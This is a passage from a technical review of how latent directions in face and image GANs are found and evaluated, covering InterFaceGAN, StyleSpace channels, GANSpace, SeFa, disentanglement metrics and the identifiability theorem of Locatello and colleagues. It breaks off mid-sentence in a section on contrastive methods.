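The edits worked for all five factors, in both directions. Faces turned smoothly from left to right, although the SVM had only learned to distinguish left-facing from right-facing faces. Many faces gained eyeglasses, although glasses are rare in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 defective faces by hand, fitted a "quality" direction to them in the same way, and repaired some faces by moving along it.

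Large steps along a direction can change a face's identity. For a random code, n·z follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved faces past that distance along the gender direction, the result no longer looked like the same person. Ordinary edits also change identity to some extent. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after editing, on a scale from 0 (same features) to 1. Gender edits scored 0.61 and smile edits 0.24 in the Progressive GAN, compared with 0.40 and 0.21 in StyleGAN's space W.

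### Entangled directions and projection

Making a face older with the Progressive GAN often made it male as well. The linear model predicts such correlations. If two factors have scores λ₁(n₁·z) and λ₂(n₂·z), their covariance over random codes is λ₁λ₂(n₁·n₂) and their standard deviations are λ₁ and λ₂, so their correlation is exactly n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between the directions. For age and gender, the cosine is 0.49, and the predictor's scores for the 500,000 generated faces have a correlation of 0.42. The cosine and correlation are also fairly close for the other strongly linked pairs, at 0.52 and 0.47 for gender and eyeglasses, and 0.38 and 0.35 for age and eyeglasses. The pose and smile directions are nearly perpendicular to all the others.

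The 2020 paper also reports the correlations in the real photographs used for training, which are close to those in the generated faces. So the entanglement largely comes from the data, since older people in the photographs are more often men and more often wear glasses. Smile and gender are nearly uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ, the dataset used for the Progressive GAN, but correlated in FFHQ, the dataset used for StyleGAN.

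What Shen and colleagues call conditional manipulation removes the overlap by projection. To change age while holding gender fixed, they replace the age direction n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁·n₂) n₂

where n₂ is the gender direction. With n₁·n₂ = 0.49, the new vector is perpendicular to n₂ and has length √(1 − 0.49²) ≈ 0.87. After rescaling to length 1, a step of size α along it changes the linear gender score by nothing and the linear age score by 0.87α, so the same change in age score takes a step about 15% longer. To hold several factors fixed, one subtracts the projection onto the plane that their directions span. For eyeglasses with both age and gender held fixed, the cosines above leave a vector of length 0.84.

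In the example faces, the older versions now keep their gender. But the new direction is only guaranteed to keep n₂·z constant, and n₂·z matched the predictor's gender label in 84.2% of the unselected faces. Features that make a face look male without affecting n₂·z can still change along the new direction. Factors that weren't included can change too. In one example from the 2020 paper, changing gender while holding eyeglasses and age fixed made the hair blend into the background.

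Projection corrects a direction after it is fitted, but balancing the training examples can prevent some of the overlap beforehand. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes balancing them so that smiling faces are equally common among the positive and negative examples of each of the other attributes. Smiling then doesn't help the SVM separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

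Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, compared the two approaches in a diffusion autoencoder, a diffusion model with an added code for the image's overall content. Their factors are action units, which are the individual muscle movements that make up facial expressions in psychology and are unrelated to network units. Some of these movements, such as raising the inner and outer parts of the eyebrows, usually occur together. Kirchner and colleagues therefore gave each linear model the labels of the other movements during fitting, so that it did not have to account for them through the code. They then projected out nuisance factors such as eyeglasses, for which their expression data had no labels.

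Kirchner and colleagues compared each edited face with a real photograph of the same person making the intended expression, using a measure of structural similarity with a maximum of 1. The plain directions scored 0.8125. Fitting with the other labels raised this slightly to 0.8233, and projection raised it to 0.8300, with standard errors of about 0.003. They also warn that projection can weaken an edit when two factors do overlap. Raising the cheeks is part of a natural smile, for instance, so a cheek-raising direction with all smiling removed may no longer produce a natural expression. In their examples, fitting with the other labels left a small, plausible overlap between the two movements, while projection removed it completely.

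### An age direction that adds eyeglasses

In StyleGAN's intermediate space W, projection failed to separate age from eyeglasses. Moving a code along the age direction made the face older and, with larger steps, added glasses. But the age direction was already almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so subtracting the projection changed almost nothing. Shen and colleagues describe StyleGAN as having learned an age direction that includes eyeglasses.

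In their 2020 paper, Shen and colleagues confirmed the effect by editing 2,000 faces and scoring them again with the predictor. Moving along the age direction in W raised the age score by 0.54, the eyeglasses score by 0.20 and the gender score by only 0.03. Nearly all pairs of directions in W were close to perpendicular, including pairs for attributes that are clearly correlated in the training photographs.

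When the cosine between the age and eyeglasses directions is zero, moving the code along the age direction leaves the linear eyeglasses score unchanged. Glasses appear anyway, so the score must miss part of what produces them. Orthogonality therefore doesn't prove that two factors are independent, and checking requires making the edit and looking at the image. Shen and colleagues suggest that linear boundaries fit poorly in W because its codes follow a more complicated distribution than the bell curve of Z.

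Cosines also cannot predict asymmetric effects, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. In the Progressive GAN, the second scoring showed that moving along the age direction barely affected the eyeglasses score (0.08), but moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the age score considerably.

Projection sometimes works in an intermediate space. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, fitted directions in the intermediate space of StyleGAN2 and found that shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Making the hair direction perpendicular to the others removed the visible change in gender. Their skin colour direction was already nearly perpendicular to the others, and projection made no clear difference to it. Whether the angle between two directions is informative seems to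 depend on the pair of factors, the generator and the labels.

### Directions fitted to image transformations

One can do without attribute labels if a program can carry out the desired change on a finished image. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, used zooming, shifting, rotating and recolouring. For each transformation they searched for the vector w that minimises

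E over z and α: L( G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α) )

Here edit(G(z), α) is the generated image after an ordinary program has changed it by an amount α, for example by enlarging it, and L is the squared difference between pixels. Shifting an image or zooming out leaves part of the frame empty, so Jahanian and colleagues compared only the part that the program could fill. The generator filled in the rest, adding sky above a daisy when it moved down and grass below it when it moved up.

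Their main generator was BigGAN, which takes a latent code and one of 1,000 object classes from the ImageNet collection. A single direction per transformation served all the classes, but the results varied widely. The direction that turned red sports cars blue left fire engines red. A redness direction recoloured jellyfish but not goldfinches, which stayed yellow. Increasing the brightness turned an erupting volcano into a dormant one. So the effect of a colour direction depends on what the generator has learned about each class.

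Every transformation also had a limit. A generated Persian cat stopped getting larger after a certain amount of zoom, and no step along the rotation direction rotated a pizza. Image quality, measured by FID, worsened sharply beyond vertical shifts of 150 pixels and also worsened beyond an eightfold zoom in or out.

Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the limits came from the training photographs, since nearly all fire engines are red and most photographers centre their subject. For 100 classes, they compared how much a property varied in the training photographs with how far the direction could move that property in generated images. Laptops, which appear at many sizes in ImageNet, could be zoomed much further than robins, which vary little in size. The correlation across classes was 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, 0.39 for vertical shifts and 0.28 for horizontal shifts. These correlations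 are statistically clear but moderate. The one for brightness accounts for about a third of the variation between classes, and the one for horizontal shifts accounts for less than a tenth. When they used a curved path through the latent space, computed by a small network, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.60.

Jahanian and colleagues tested the same idea more directly by changing the training data. They trained small GANs on handwritten digits, with and without adding shifted, zoomed or rotated copies. With the added copies, the digits kept their shape under larger transformations. Training the generator and the direction together reduced the error further. Neither method worked on the small photographs of CIFAR10, where joint training did worst of all.

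Edits can sometimes go beyond the range of the training data. In StyleGAN, moving along a colour direction produced green faces, although the training photographs contain none. StyleGAN could change colour without changing the picture's structure, but its shifts and zooms distorted the objects.

A fitted transformation gives direct evidence of control, because the search optimises the effect on the image without using a classifier. It gives weaker evidence about how the model is organised. The search adjusts about 512 numbers to imitate a zoom as closely as possible, and it would return a vector even if nothing in the generator corresponded to distance from the camera. The best sign of such a correspondence is that the same vector works across hundreds of classes.

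### Single channels in StyleSpace

Moving along a direction in W changes the styles of every layer. Wu and colleagues looked for much smaller controls among the individual style channels of StyleGAN2, each of which scales one feature map.

They began with channels that affect one region of the image. For each channel u, they computed the gradient of every pixel with respect to that channel, which is how much the pixel would change if the channel changed slightly. The matching of units to objects in *GAN Dissection* measured where a unit is active. The gradient measures where a channel has an effect, so it already amounts to a very small intervention. Wu and colleagues reduced the gradient map to a 32 × 32 grid, kept as many of its strongest cells as the region c occupies, and scored the overlap with the region's mask M_c:

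overlap(u, c) = |strongest cells ∩ M_c| / |M_c|²

Dividing by the square of the region's size favours small regions, where a close match is less likely by chance. If hair occupies 200 cells and the channel's strongest cells cover 150 of them, the score is 150/40,000, or about 0.004. If an ear occupies 10 cells and the channel's strongest cells cover 6, the score is 6/100, or 0.06. A channel counts as locally active if the same region scores highest in most of 1,000 images and the second most frequent top-scoring region does so at most half as often.

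In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps met this test. About 35% of them affect clothes and 21% affect hair. The bedroom model had 421 such channels and the car model had 913. In all three models, they were mostly in the middle layers. Separate channels change whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. For most regions of the face, at least half of the ten most localised channels made a change that Wu and colleagues found meaningful, though they point out that this count is subjective.

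To find a channel for a chosen attribute, such as grey hair, they started from example images. For each example they expressed every style channel as its distance from the average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. For channel u, let μ_u be the mean of these distances over the examples and σ_u their spread. The relevance of the channel is

θ_u = |μ_u| / σ_u

A channel scores 4 if its values in grey-haired faces average 2 standard deviations above the overall mean with a spread of 0.5, and 0.5 if they average 0.5 above with a spread of 1. The score's practical advantage over an SVM is that it needs no negative examples, which for blond hair would have to cover every other hair colour.

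θ only measures correlation, so a channel that controls wrinkles would also take unusual values in grey-haired faces. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked the channels using 1,000 examples of each attribute, then changed each of the top 30 by hand and looked at the result. Of 26 attributes, 16 had at least one channel that changed the attribute and little else. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel was such a channel.

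With only 10, 20 or 30 example images for sideburns, smiling and grey hair, the top five channels often included a verified one. With 20 examples and a search limited to channels active in the relevant part of the face, they did so more than 92% of the time. InterFaceGAN, by comparison, needs about 20,000 examples to find one direction.

Wu and colleagues found no clean single channel for the other 10 attributes: young, chubby, high cheekbones, big lips, big nose, bags under the eyes, brown hair, straight hair, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. Several of these are correlated with other features in the training photographs, as high cheekbones are with smiling. A convincing change of age needs several channels, because the model has separate ones for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. But the ranking by θ missed separate channels for arched and bushy eyebrows that the gradient method had found,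 so failing to find a channel is weak evidence that the model has none.

Several channels can also control the same attribute. Eyeglasses had four, and bangs had several that each produced a different kind of fringe. In *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022) note that more than 300 channels affect hair, and they cluster channels with similar effects so that a user doesn't have to try them all. A hair channel can reliably change hair even though the model has many other ways to do so, as with the tree units in the church generator.

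Editing a single channel can change one attribute cleanly, but editors that change many styles at once still alter attributes they weren't meant to. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) reports that adding bangs to a man's face with an existing text-guided editor for StyleGAN2 also changed the layers tied to gender and face shape and those tied to makeup. The paper attributes this to training photographs in which most people with bangs are women. Another remedy is to confine an edit to one region. *StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) gives hair, face and background separate latent codes and applies an edit, such as an InterFaceGAN direction, to only one of them.

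### Measuring what else an edit changes

The disentanglement scores given earlier for Z, W and S (0.31, 0.54 and 0.75) come from observing random faces, using only the 2% with the highest and the 2% with the lowest classifier output for each attribute. They do not measure the effect of changing a coordinate. Wu and colleagues proposed Attribute Dependency (AD) for this, which measures how much an edit to one attribute changes the others.

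They start with faces that show little of the target attribute, say grey hair, and push each one until the output of a grey-hair classifier has changed by a fixed amount. The output in question is the logit, the raw number that the classifier converts into a probability. Fixing this amount makes the comparison fair, because a method could otherwise look clean simply by changing very little. Then they run the classifiers for all the other attributes before and after the edit and average the changes:

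mean AD = E[ (1/k) · Σ over i ≠ t of Δl_i / σ(l_i) ]

Here t is the target attribute, k is the number of other attributes, Δl_i is the change in the logit for attribute i, and σ(l_i) is the standard deviation of that logit over a large set of generated faces. If the logits of three other attributes changed by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, the mean AD would be 0.2. A second version uses the largest change instead of the average, which makes it easier to detect an edit that changes one other attribute a lot but has little effect on the rest.

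Classifiers also respond to irrelevant details, so Wu and colleagues added a control group. They kept the styles fixed and redrew only the random noise that determines fine texture. The logits still changed a little, which gives a baseline for interpreting the other values.

On 3,000 faces, single style channels had a lower mean AD than InterFaceGAN directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick at every edit strength. They also did better than GANSpace, which finds directions without labels, and changed the person's identity less according to a separate face-recognition network. In the example images, InterFaceGAN's grey hair direction added wrinkles, and its lipstick direction sometimes produced a different person. The comparison covered only three attributes, which Wu and colleagues chose because all three methods had a control for them. Each of these attributes has a clean style channel,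 and the comparison did not test others such as age or high cheekbones.

### One classifier for finding and grading

Most of the numbers in this section depend on classifiers both to find the directions or channels and to score the edits. In InterFaceGAN, the same predictor chose the faces from which the SVM learned the directions and scored the edited faces. If that predictor had learned from its training photographs to treat glasses as a sign of age, the 10,000 "oldest" faces would include too many with glasses, and the fitted direction would add glasses. The predictor would then score the edited faces as older, even if a person saw the same young face with glasses on. This could partly explain why the age direction in W adds eyeglasses, although the real correlation between age and glasses in the photographs could also produce that effect.

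Classifiers do make errors of this kind. A lipstick classifier trained on real photographs can label a man with strong lipstick as wearing none, and a grey-hair classifier can miss grey hair on a woman. Wu and colleagues, who report these errors, respond by using only changes in the logit, which follow the visible change better than the logit's sign does. This helps when a classifier's threshold is in the wrong place for men, but not when the lipstick logit rises whenever a face becomes more feminine. In that case, AD would count an edit that changes only gender as also adding lipstick. No version of AD can measure a change for which there is no classifier, such as a different background.

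StyleSpace is less exposed to the problem than InterFaceGAN because people looked at each channel's effect before accepting it. But the same classifiers supplied its examples of grey hair and graded the edits. Grading with a second classifier removes only part of this circularity if both learned from the same photographs, since they may have picked up the same correlations.

Kirchner and colleagues separated the two steps further. They fitted their directions to existing annotations of real faces and graded the edits with a commercial program, FaceReader. They also checked that FaceReader's measurements of the real photographs showed roughly the same correlations between facial movements as the annotations did. In FaceReader's measurements, the average correlation between movements fell from 0.16 in the real photographs to 0.09 in the generated ones. Part of this drop comes from the design,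 because each generated face has exactly one movement switched on, which breaks up the usual combinations even if the edits are imperfect. Kirchner and colleagues encourage further checks by human coders.

Human judgement is the most obvious alternative to a classifier, and it need not be expensive. Simsar and colleagues asked 25 people to rate how disentangled a set of edits looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their style channels averaged 4.32, against 2.46 for GANSpace and 2.91 for SeFa, another method that needs no labels. Balakrishnan and colleagues used people for both steps, explicitly to keep a classifier's biases out of their directions. They fitted the directions to paid annotators' labels for 5,000 random faces, then had annotators label 8,000 faces edited to vary skin colour, hair length and gender. Each image received five ratings per attribute. The half a million ratings took about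 ten hours to collect and cost 1.2 cents each.

The second round of labels was needed because edits could fail, as in one set of faces where the generator was supposed to produce a woman but annotators saw a man. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore relied on the annotators' labels rather than the intended edit to determine what each image showed, and adjusted statistically for attributes that had changed by accident. They later found that earrings, which they had not asked annotators to label, may still have affected their results.

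## Latent directions found without labels

A classifier can help find only factors that somebody thought of in advance. In 2020, three papers presented methods for finding latent directions without naming a factor or labelling an image. Each method computes a quantity from the generator alone and returns the directions that score best on it. People then look at the edited images and decide what, if anything, each direction does.

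### Directions that a second network can tell apart

A step in a random latent direction usually changes several factors at once, and different random directions change overlapping sets of factors. Voynov and Babenko therefore searched for a set of directions whose effects are easy to tell apart (*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, 2020).

They keep the generator G fixed and train a matrix A together with a second network, the reconstructor. A has one column a_k for each of K directions. For every training example, they draw a random code z, a direction number k and a shift ε between −6 and 6, and generate the two images G(z) and G(z + εa_k). The reconstructor receives both images and has to guess which direction separates them (k̂) and how far the code moved (ε̂). Training adjusts A and the reconstructor to minimise

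E over z, k, ε: L_cl(k, k̂) + λ |ε − ε̂|

The classification loss L_cl is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reconstructor assigned to the correct direction. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The weight λ is 0.25. The loss also depends on A, so training moves the columns of A toward directions that the reconstructor can recognise. In a generator of handwritten digits, one column at first changed which digit appeared, but by the end of training it changed only the thickness of the strokes.

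The loss has trivial solutions. When Voynov and Babenko did not constrain the columns' lengths, many columns grew very long. After a huge shift c, G(z + c) looks almost the same for every z, so the reconstructor can identify the direction from the second image alone. They therefore fixed every column's length at 1 and, for some generators, also made the columns perpendicular to each other.

Even with short columns, some directions abruptly turn every image into the same picture. The reconstructor can easily identify such a direction but can't predict from the picture how far the code moved, so the shift term penalises the direction. On the digits, removing the shift term left the reconstructor's accuracy unchanged at 0.88, but the share of directions that people found interpretable fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Raising the shift term's weight, λ, to 2 lowered the share to 0.25 because most of the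 directions became similar.

Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning judged the directions. They looked at ten random images moved along each direction and marked it as interpretable if it changed all ten in the same way and affected only one, easily understood factor. They also rated random directions and the coordinate axes of the latent space. Each table cell gives the share of interpretable directions, followed by the accuracy of a reconstructor trained to tell the directions apart.

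| Generator | Random directions | Coordinate axes | Learned directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 / 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.88 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.89 | 0.26 / 0.99 |
| Progressive GAN, celebrity faces | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.82 | 0.30 / 0.90 |
| BigGAN, 1,000 object classes | 0.19 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.85 |

For the digits and anime faces, the learned directions are clearly better than both baselines, random directions and coordinate axes. For the celebrity faces they are no better than random directions, and for BigGAN they are barely better than the axes. BigGAN's codes follow the same normal distribution in every direction, so the distribution alone gives the axes no advantage. The axes probably do well because this version of BigGAN splits z into pieces and feeds each piece to a different layer, so each coordinate affects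 only one level of the picture.

The types of change fit this explanation. In BigGAN, 83% of the interpretable axes changed colour or texture, while 84% of the interpretable random directions changed geometry, all of them by zooming. The learned directions were more evenly spread. 45% changed geometry, 35% texture and 20% colour, so the method found a more varied set even where its overall rate was hardly higher. One learned direction fades the background to white and leaves the object alone. Voynov and Babenko used it to produce object masks automatically, then trained a network on the masks to find the main object in real photographs. The network's average error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, competitive with methods that used the same amount of labelling.

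The accuracies in the table are poor predictors of the interpretability ratings. A reconstructor distinguished random directions in the anime generator with 85% accuracy, but assessors found none of them interpretable. In BigGAN, learning only 15 directions instead of 120 raised the accuracy from 0.85 to 0.99 but lowered the share rated interpretable from 0.69 to 0.30. With so few directions, each can mix several factors and still be easy to distinguish from the others.

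Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) saw the same mismatch on chest CT scans in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*. They applied the method to a GAN and to a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing images. When they searched for 100 directions, the larger of two reconstructors was more accurate, but the smaller one gave more directions that were easy to interpret.

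Both generators had the same eight directions, including ones for rotation, breast size and the slice's position along the body. Schön and colleagues conclude from the position direction that the models capture the body's 3D structure, although the models were trained only on separate 2D slices. Moving along this direction does produce slices in anatomical order, but a model could learn how slices gradually change along the chest without representing a solid body.

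### Principal components of the latent space

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for directions of large variance. PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads the most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. It is useless in Z, where the spread is equal in every direction, but useful in StyleGAN's intermediate space W, because the mapping network has reshaped the cloud.

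For StyleGAN, they draw a million random codes, run each through the mapping network to get w, and apply PCA to the results. This takes about two minutes. With the components as the columns of a matrix V, an edit is

w′ = w + Vx

where x holds one slider value per component. BigGAN has no W, so they apply PCA to the activations y of its first linear layer and carry the components back to z by regression. If x_j is how far sample j lies along a component, the matching direction u in the latent space minimises

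Σ over j of ‖u x_j − z_j‖²

The solution is u = Σ x_j z_j / Σ x_j², a sum of the codes, each weighted in proportion to its signed distance along the component.

Many components still mix factors. In the StyleGAN2 face model, the second component turns the head and also changes gender. Härkönen and colleagues reduce such mixing by applying a component only to the inputs of chosen layers. When applied only to the first three layers, the second component turns the head with little other change. Another component changes lighting, age and hairstyle together, but mostly lighting when applied only from the sixth layer on. They found these combinations by moving sliders and looking at the images, so although the components can be computed without labels, a person still has to choose the layers and name the result.

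GANSpace reports that large changes of layout and viewpoint were confined to about the first 20 principal components in all the models it examined. It also compares principal components with random directions in a StyleGAN2 model of cats. Fixing the first 8 principal coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the cat's pose and the camera angle roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background varied. Randomising the first 8 and fixing the rest did the reverse. With 8 random directions instead, fixing them held almost nothing constant, and randomising them changed almost nothing.

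Part of this contrast follows from the choice of high-variance directions. Eight random directions out of 512 carry on average 1.6% of the variance, so randomising them could hardly have changed much. The split between pose and appearance is more informative, because large variance alone doesn't explain why the first few components affect mainly pose. A stricter baseline would have been random mixtures of the first 20 or so components, which also carry a lot of variance.

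### Eigenvectors of a weight matrix

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed neither training nor samples. Their method, SeFa, reads the directions off the generator's weights in less than a second. It starts from the first step of the generator, which in most GANs multiplies the code by a weight matrix A and adds an offset b:

y = Az + b

Moving the code by αn, where n has length 1, gives A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn. The change αAn is the same for every image. If An is zero, the edit does nothing at all, so Shen and Zhou look for the n that makes An as long as possible:

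maximise ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

To include the constraint, they subtract λ(nᵀn − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to n to zero. This gives 2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, or

AᵀAn = λn

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that the matrix only stretches. Multiplying both sides of AᵀAn = λn by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For k different directions, SeFa takes the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues, which are perpendicular. In StyleGAN, A is the affine map from w to the styles, and Shen and Zhou stack the matrices of several layers to analyse them together.

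SeFa and GANSpace find the same directions in BigGAN's first layer, given enough samples. This layer computes y = Az + b, so if the codes z have variance 1 in every direction, y has covariance AAᵀ. GANSpace applies PCA to y, which gives the eigenvectors v of AAᵀ, then uses regression to map each v to a multiple of Aᵀv in latent space. Since AᵀA(Aᵀv) = Aᵀ(AAᵀv) = λAᵀv, Aᵀv is an eigenvector of AᵀA, and these eigenvectors are the directions SeFa finds.

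Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, argue that GANSpace and SeFa typically give almost identical results. They instead propose independent component analysis of the weights, which looks for directions that are statistically independent and not merely uncorrelated. In StyleGAN, however, GANSpace uses only the distribution of w, while SeFa uses only how later layers respond to w. When Shen and Zhou compared the two methods on StyleGAN faces, people judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute more adequately in 59% of cases.

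### The re-scoring table

Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which fits its directions to classifier labels. They moved 2,000 Progressive GAN faces along each direction and measured how much an attribute predictor's scores changed.

| Direction | Method | Pose | Gender | Age | Eyeglasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | InterFaceGAN | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
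| Pose | SeFa | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Eyeglasses | InterFaceGAN | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Eyeglasses | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Smile | InterFaceGAN | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
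| Smile | SeFa | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.16 |

Labels don't guarantee a direction that changes mainly the labelled factor. InterFaceGAN's smile direction is the cleanest in the table, raising the smile score by 0.60 and hardly changing anything else. Its eyeglasses direction is the worst of the labelled ones, because it raises the gender score by 0.37 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24. The two scores may not be on the same scale, but an edit that changes gender this much is not a clean eyeglasses edit.

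SeFa does about as well as InterFaceGAN on pose. Its gender direction is much less disentangled and raises the age score more (0.46) than its age direction does (0.34). SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses, and the eyeglasses row in the table is identical to the gender row.

In the text, Shen and Zhou instead say that age and eyeglasses share a direction, because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often. This contradicts the table, where the age direction lowers the gender score by 0.25 and the eyeglasses direction raises it by 0.55. They also say that SeFa misses eyeglasses because it looks only for large variations and glasses are not one. This explanation fits the table better, since the largest change in the eyeglasses score among SeFa's five rows is −0.16, from the smile direction.

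### Disallowed combinations

Some side effects of unlabelled directions seem to come from how people take photographs. When Härkönen and colleagues made a car sportier, an open road appeared behind it, and a more family-friendly car appeared in woods or city streets. They suggest that the model learned this from marketing photographs. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Pushing a gender direction to its male extreme placed the person in front of a microphone. Conversely, no component of the face model shifts the face within the frame, because the training photographs were all aligned in the same way.

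Some edits fail on certain images. Härkönen and colleagues call these cases "disallowed combinations". A direction that adds wrinkles to adult faces had no significant effect on a child's. Makeup and lipstick directions that worked on female faces had little or no effect on male ones. By combining directions for masculinity and adulthood, the researchers could produce every combination except a masculine child.

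These failures resemble the attempt to add a door to the sky of a church scene, where no door appeared. The wrinkles direction adds the same vector to every code, but the later layers respond to the whole code and produce no wrinkles on a child's face. The direction's effect depends on the rest of the face, so it does not represent wrinkles by itself.

A plausible explanation is that the training photographs contain no wrinkled children and few men in lipstick. The generator's behaviour doesn't prove this, because GANs also leave out things that their training photographs do contain, as the church and bedroom generators did with people. Separating the two explanations would require counting the combinations in the photographs.

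### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can recover separate factors from unlabelled images without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

Suppose that faces vary in only two factors, age a and smile s, which are independent and follow the same bell curve with mean 0. Now define two mixtures:

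u = (a + s)/√2 and v = (a − s)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as a and s. A generator could take u and v as its inputs, convert them back to a and s, and draw the face. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies as a generator that takes a and s directly, yet each of its inputs would change both age and smile. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which generator made them.

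The theorem extends this to any number of factors above one and to any independent factors with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. The proof constructs them:

f = g⁻¹ ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ R ∘ h ∘ g

The function f first applies g, which replaces each coordinate by its cumulative probability, a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then h turns these values into normally distributed ones. R is a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries, so it mixes all the coordinates while keeping them independent. The inverses of h and g then restore the original distributions. A method that separates the factors z must therefore mix the alternative factors f(z), and the images provide no evidence for preferring either set.

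Locatello and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the task hopeless in practice, because real data and real models have structure that a method can exploit. But their experiments show that such structure can be unreliable. They trained more than 12,000 models, all VAE variants, on seven simple datasets with known true factors. The choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

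The theorem doesn't directly rule out the three GAN methods, because they have access to the generator's weights and layers and the latent code for each picture, not just a set of images. But GAN training scored only images, so the loss did not reward aligning the latent coordinates with age or smile. In a plain GAN, rotating z and applying the reverse rotation to the first weight matrix leaves the training loss unchanged. Any preference for one set of directions has to come from the network's architecture, the course of training, or the search method's assumption about what a factor looks like.

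### Distinguishability, variance and gain

Voynov and Babenko's method assumes that factors are easy to tell apart, but mixtures of factors can be just as easy, so a low reconstructor loss doesn't show that each direction changes only one factor. For example, one direction might make a face older and more smiling, while another makes it older and less smiling. The reconstructor can learn to distinguish these two directions just as well as one that changes only age and one that changes only the smile.

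GANSpace assumes that factors have large variance. Suppose W has perpendicular axes for age and masculinity, each with variance 1, and the training photographs give the two a correlation of 0.4. PCA then returns the diagonals. The first component, with variance 1.4, makes faces older and more masculine, and the second, with variance 0.6, makes them older and less masculine. PCA also ranks a small but important change, such as adding glasses, below a large but unimportant one.

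SeFa assumes that factors have high gain, meaning that a small step in the code causes a large change in the values computed directly from it. The scale of those values is partly arbitrary. In StyleGAN2, they are styles, each of which multiplies certain convolution weights. Multiplying a style's row of A and its offset by ten, and dividing the matching convolution weights by ten, would leave every image the same but change AᵀA and its eigenvectors. Zhang and Schomaker note that implementations usually normalise A first. Normalising each row would remove the arbitrary scale, but every style channel would then count equally, including those with little visible effect.

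An interpretable direction found by any of these methods is still evidence of control. But the objectives only select candidates, and a human or a classifier must establish that a candidate changes only age, for example. Random baselines are therefore important. If 29% of random directions in a face generator are interpretable, a handful of good examples is weak evidence for a new method.

Stronger assumptions can make the factors recoverable in principle. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) defines factors by their effects, requiring that small changes in two different factors alter an image's list of pixel values in perpendicular directions. Together with some technical conditions, this determines the factors up to their order and scale if they are independent and at most one follows a bell curve, or if they are dependent but every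 combination of their values can occur.

Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 3, 6 or 9 known factors. Models without the perpendicularity constraint fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Models with the constraint did much better and often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent.

The proof gives little assurance that the factors found in this section's GANs are unique. Every coordinate of z follows a bell curve, and Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal coordinates of W in StyleGAN2 are also nearly independent and close to bell-shaped. The absence of masculine children also suggests that some combinations of factors cannot occur. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about pretrained text generators, where the conditions for a unique answer generally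 fail. The practical question is therefore which of many equally valid factorisations is useful.

A little supervision also gets around the theorem. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) reports that pairs of images that share some factors can be enough, even without labels identifying the shared factors.

### Contrastive methods and the move to diffusion models

Later work kept the idea of distinguishable directions but compared their effects inside the generator. Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, move each code z_i along each direction k and record the resulting change f_i^k in the activations of an intermediate layer. Their loss for one edited code is

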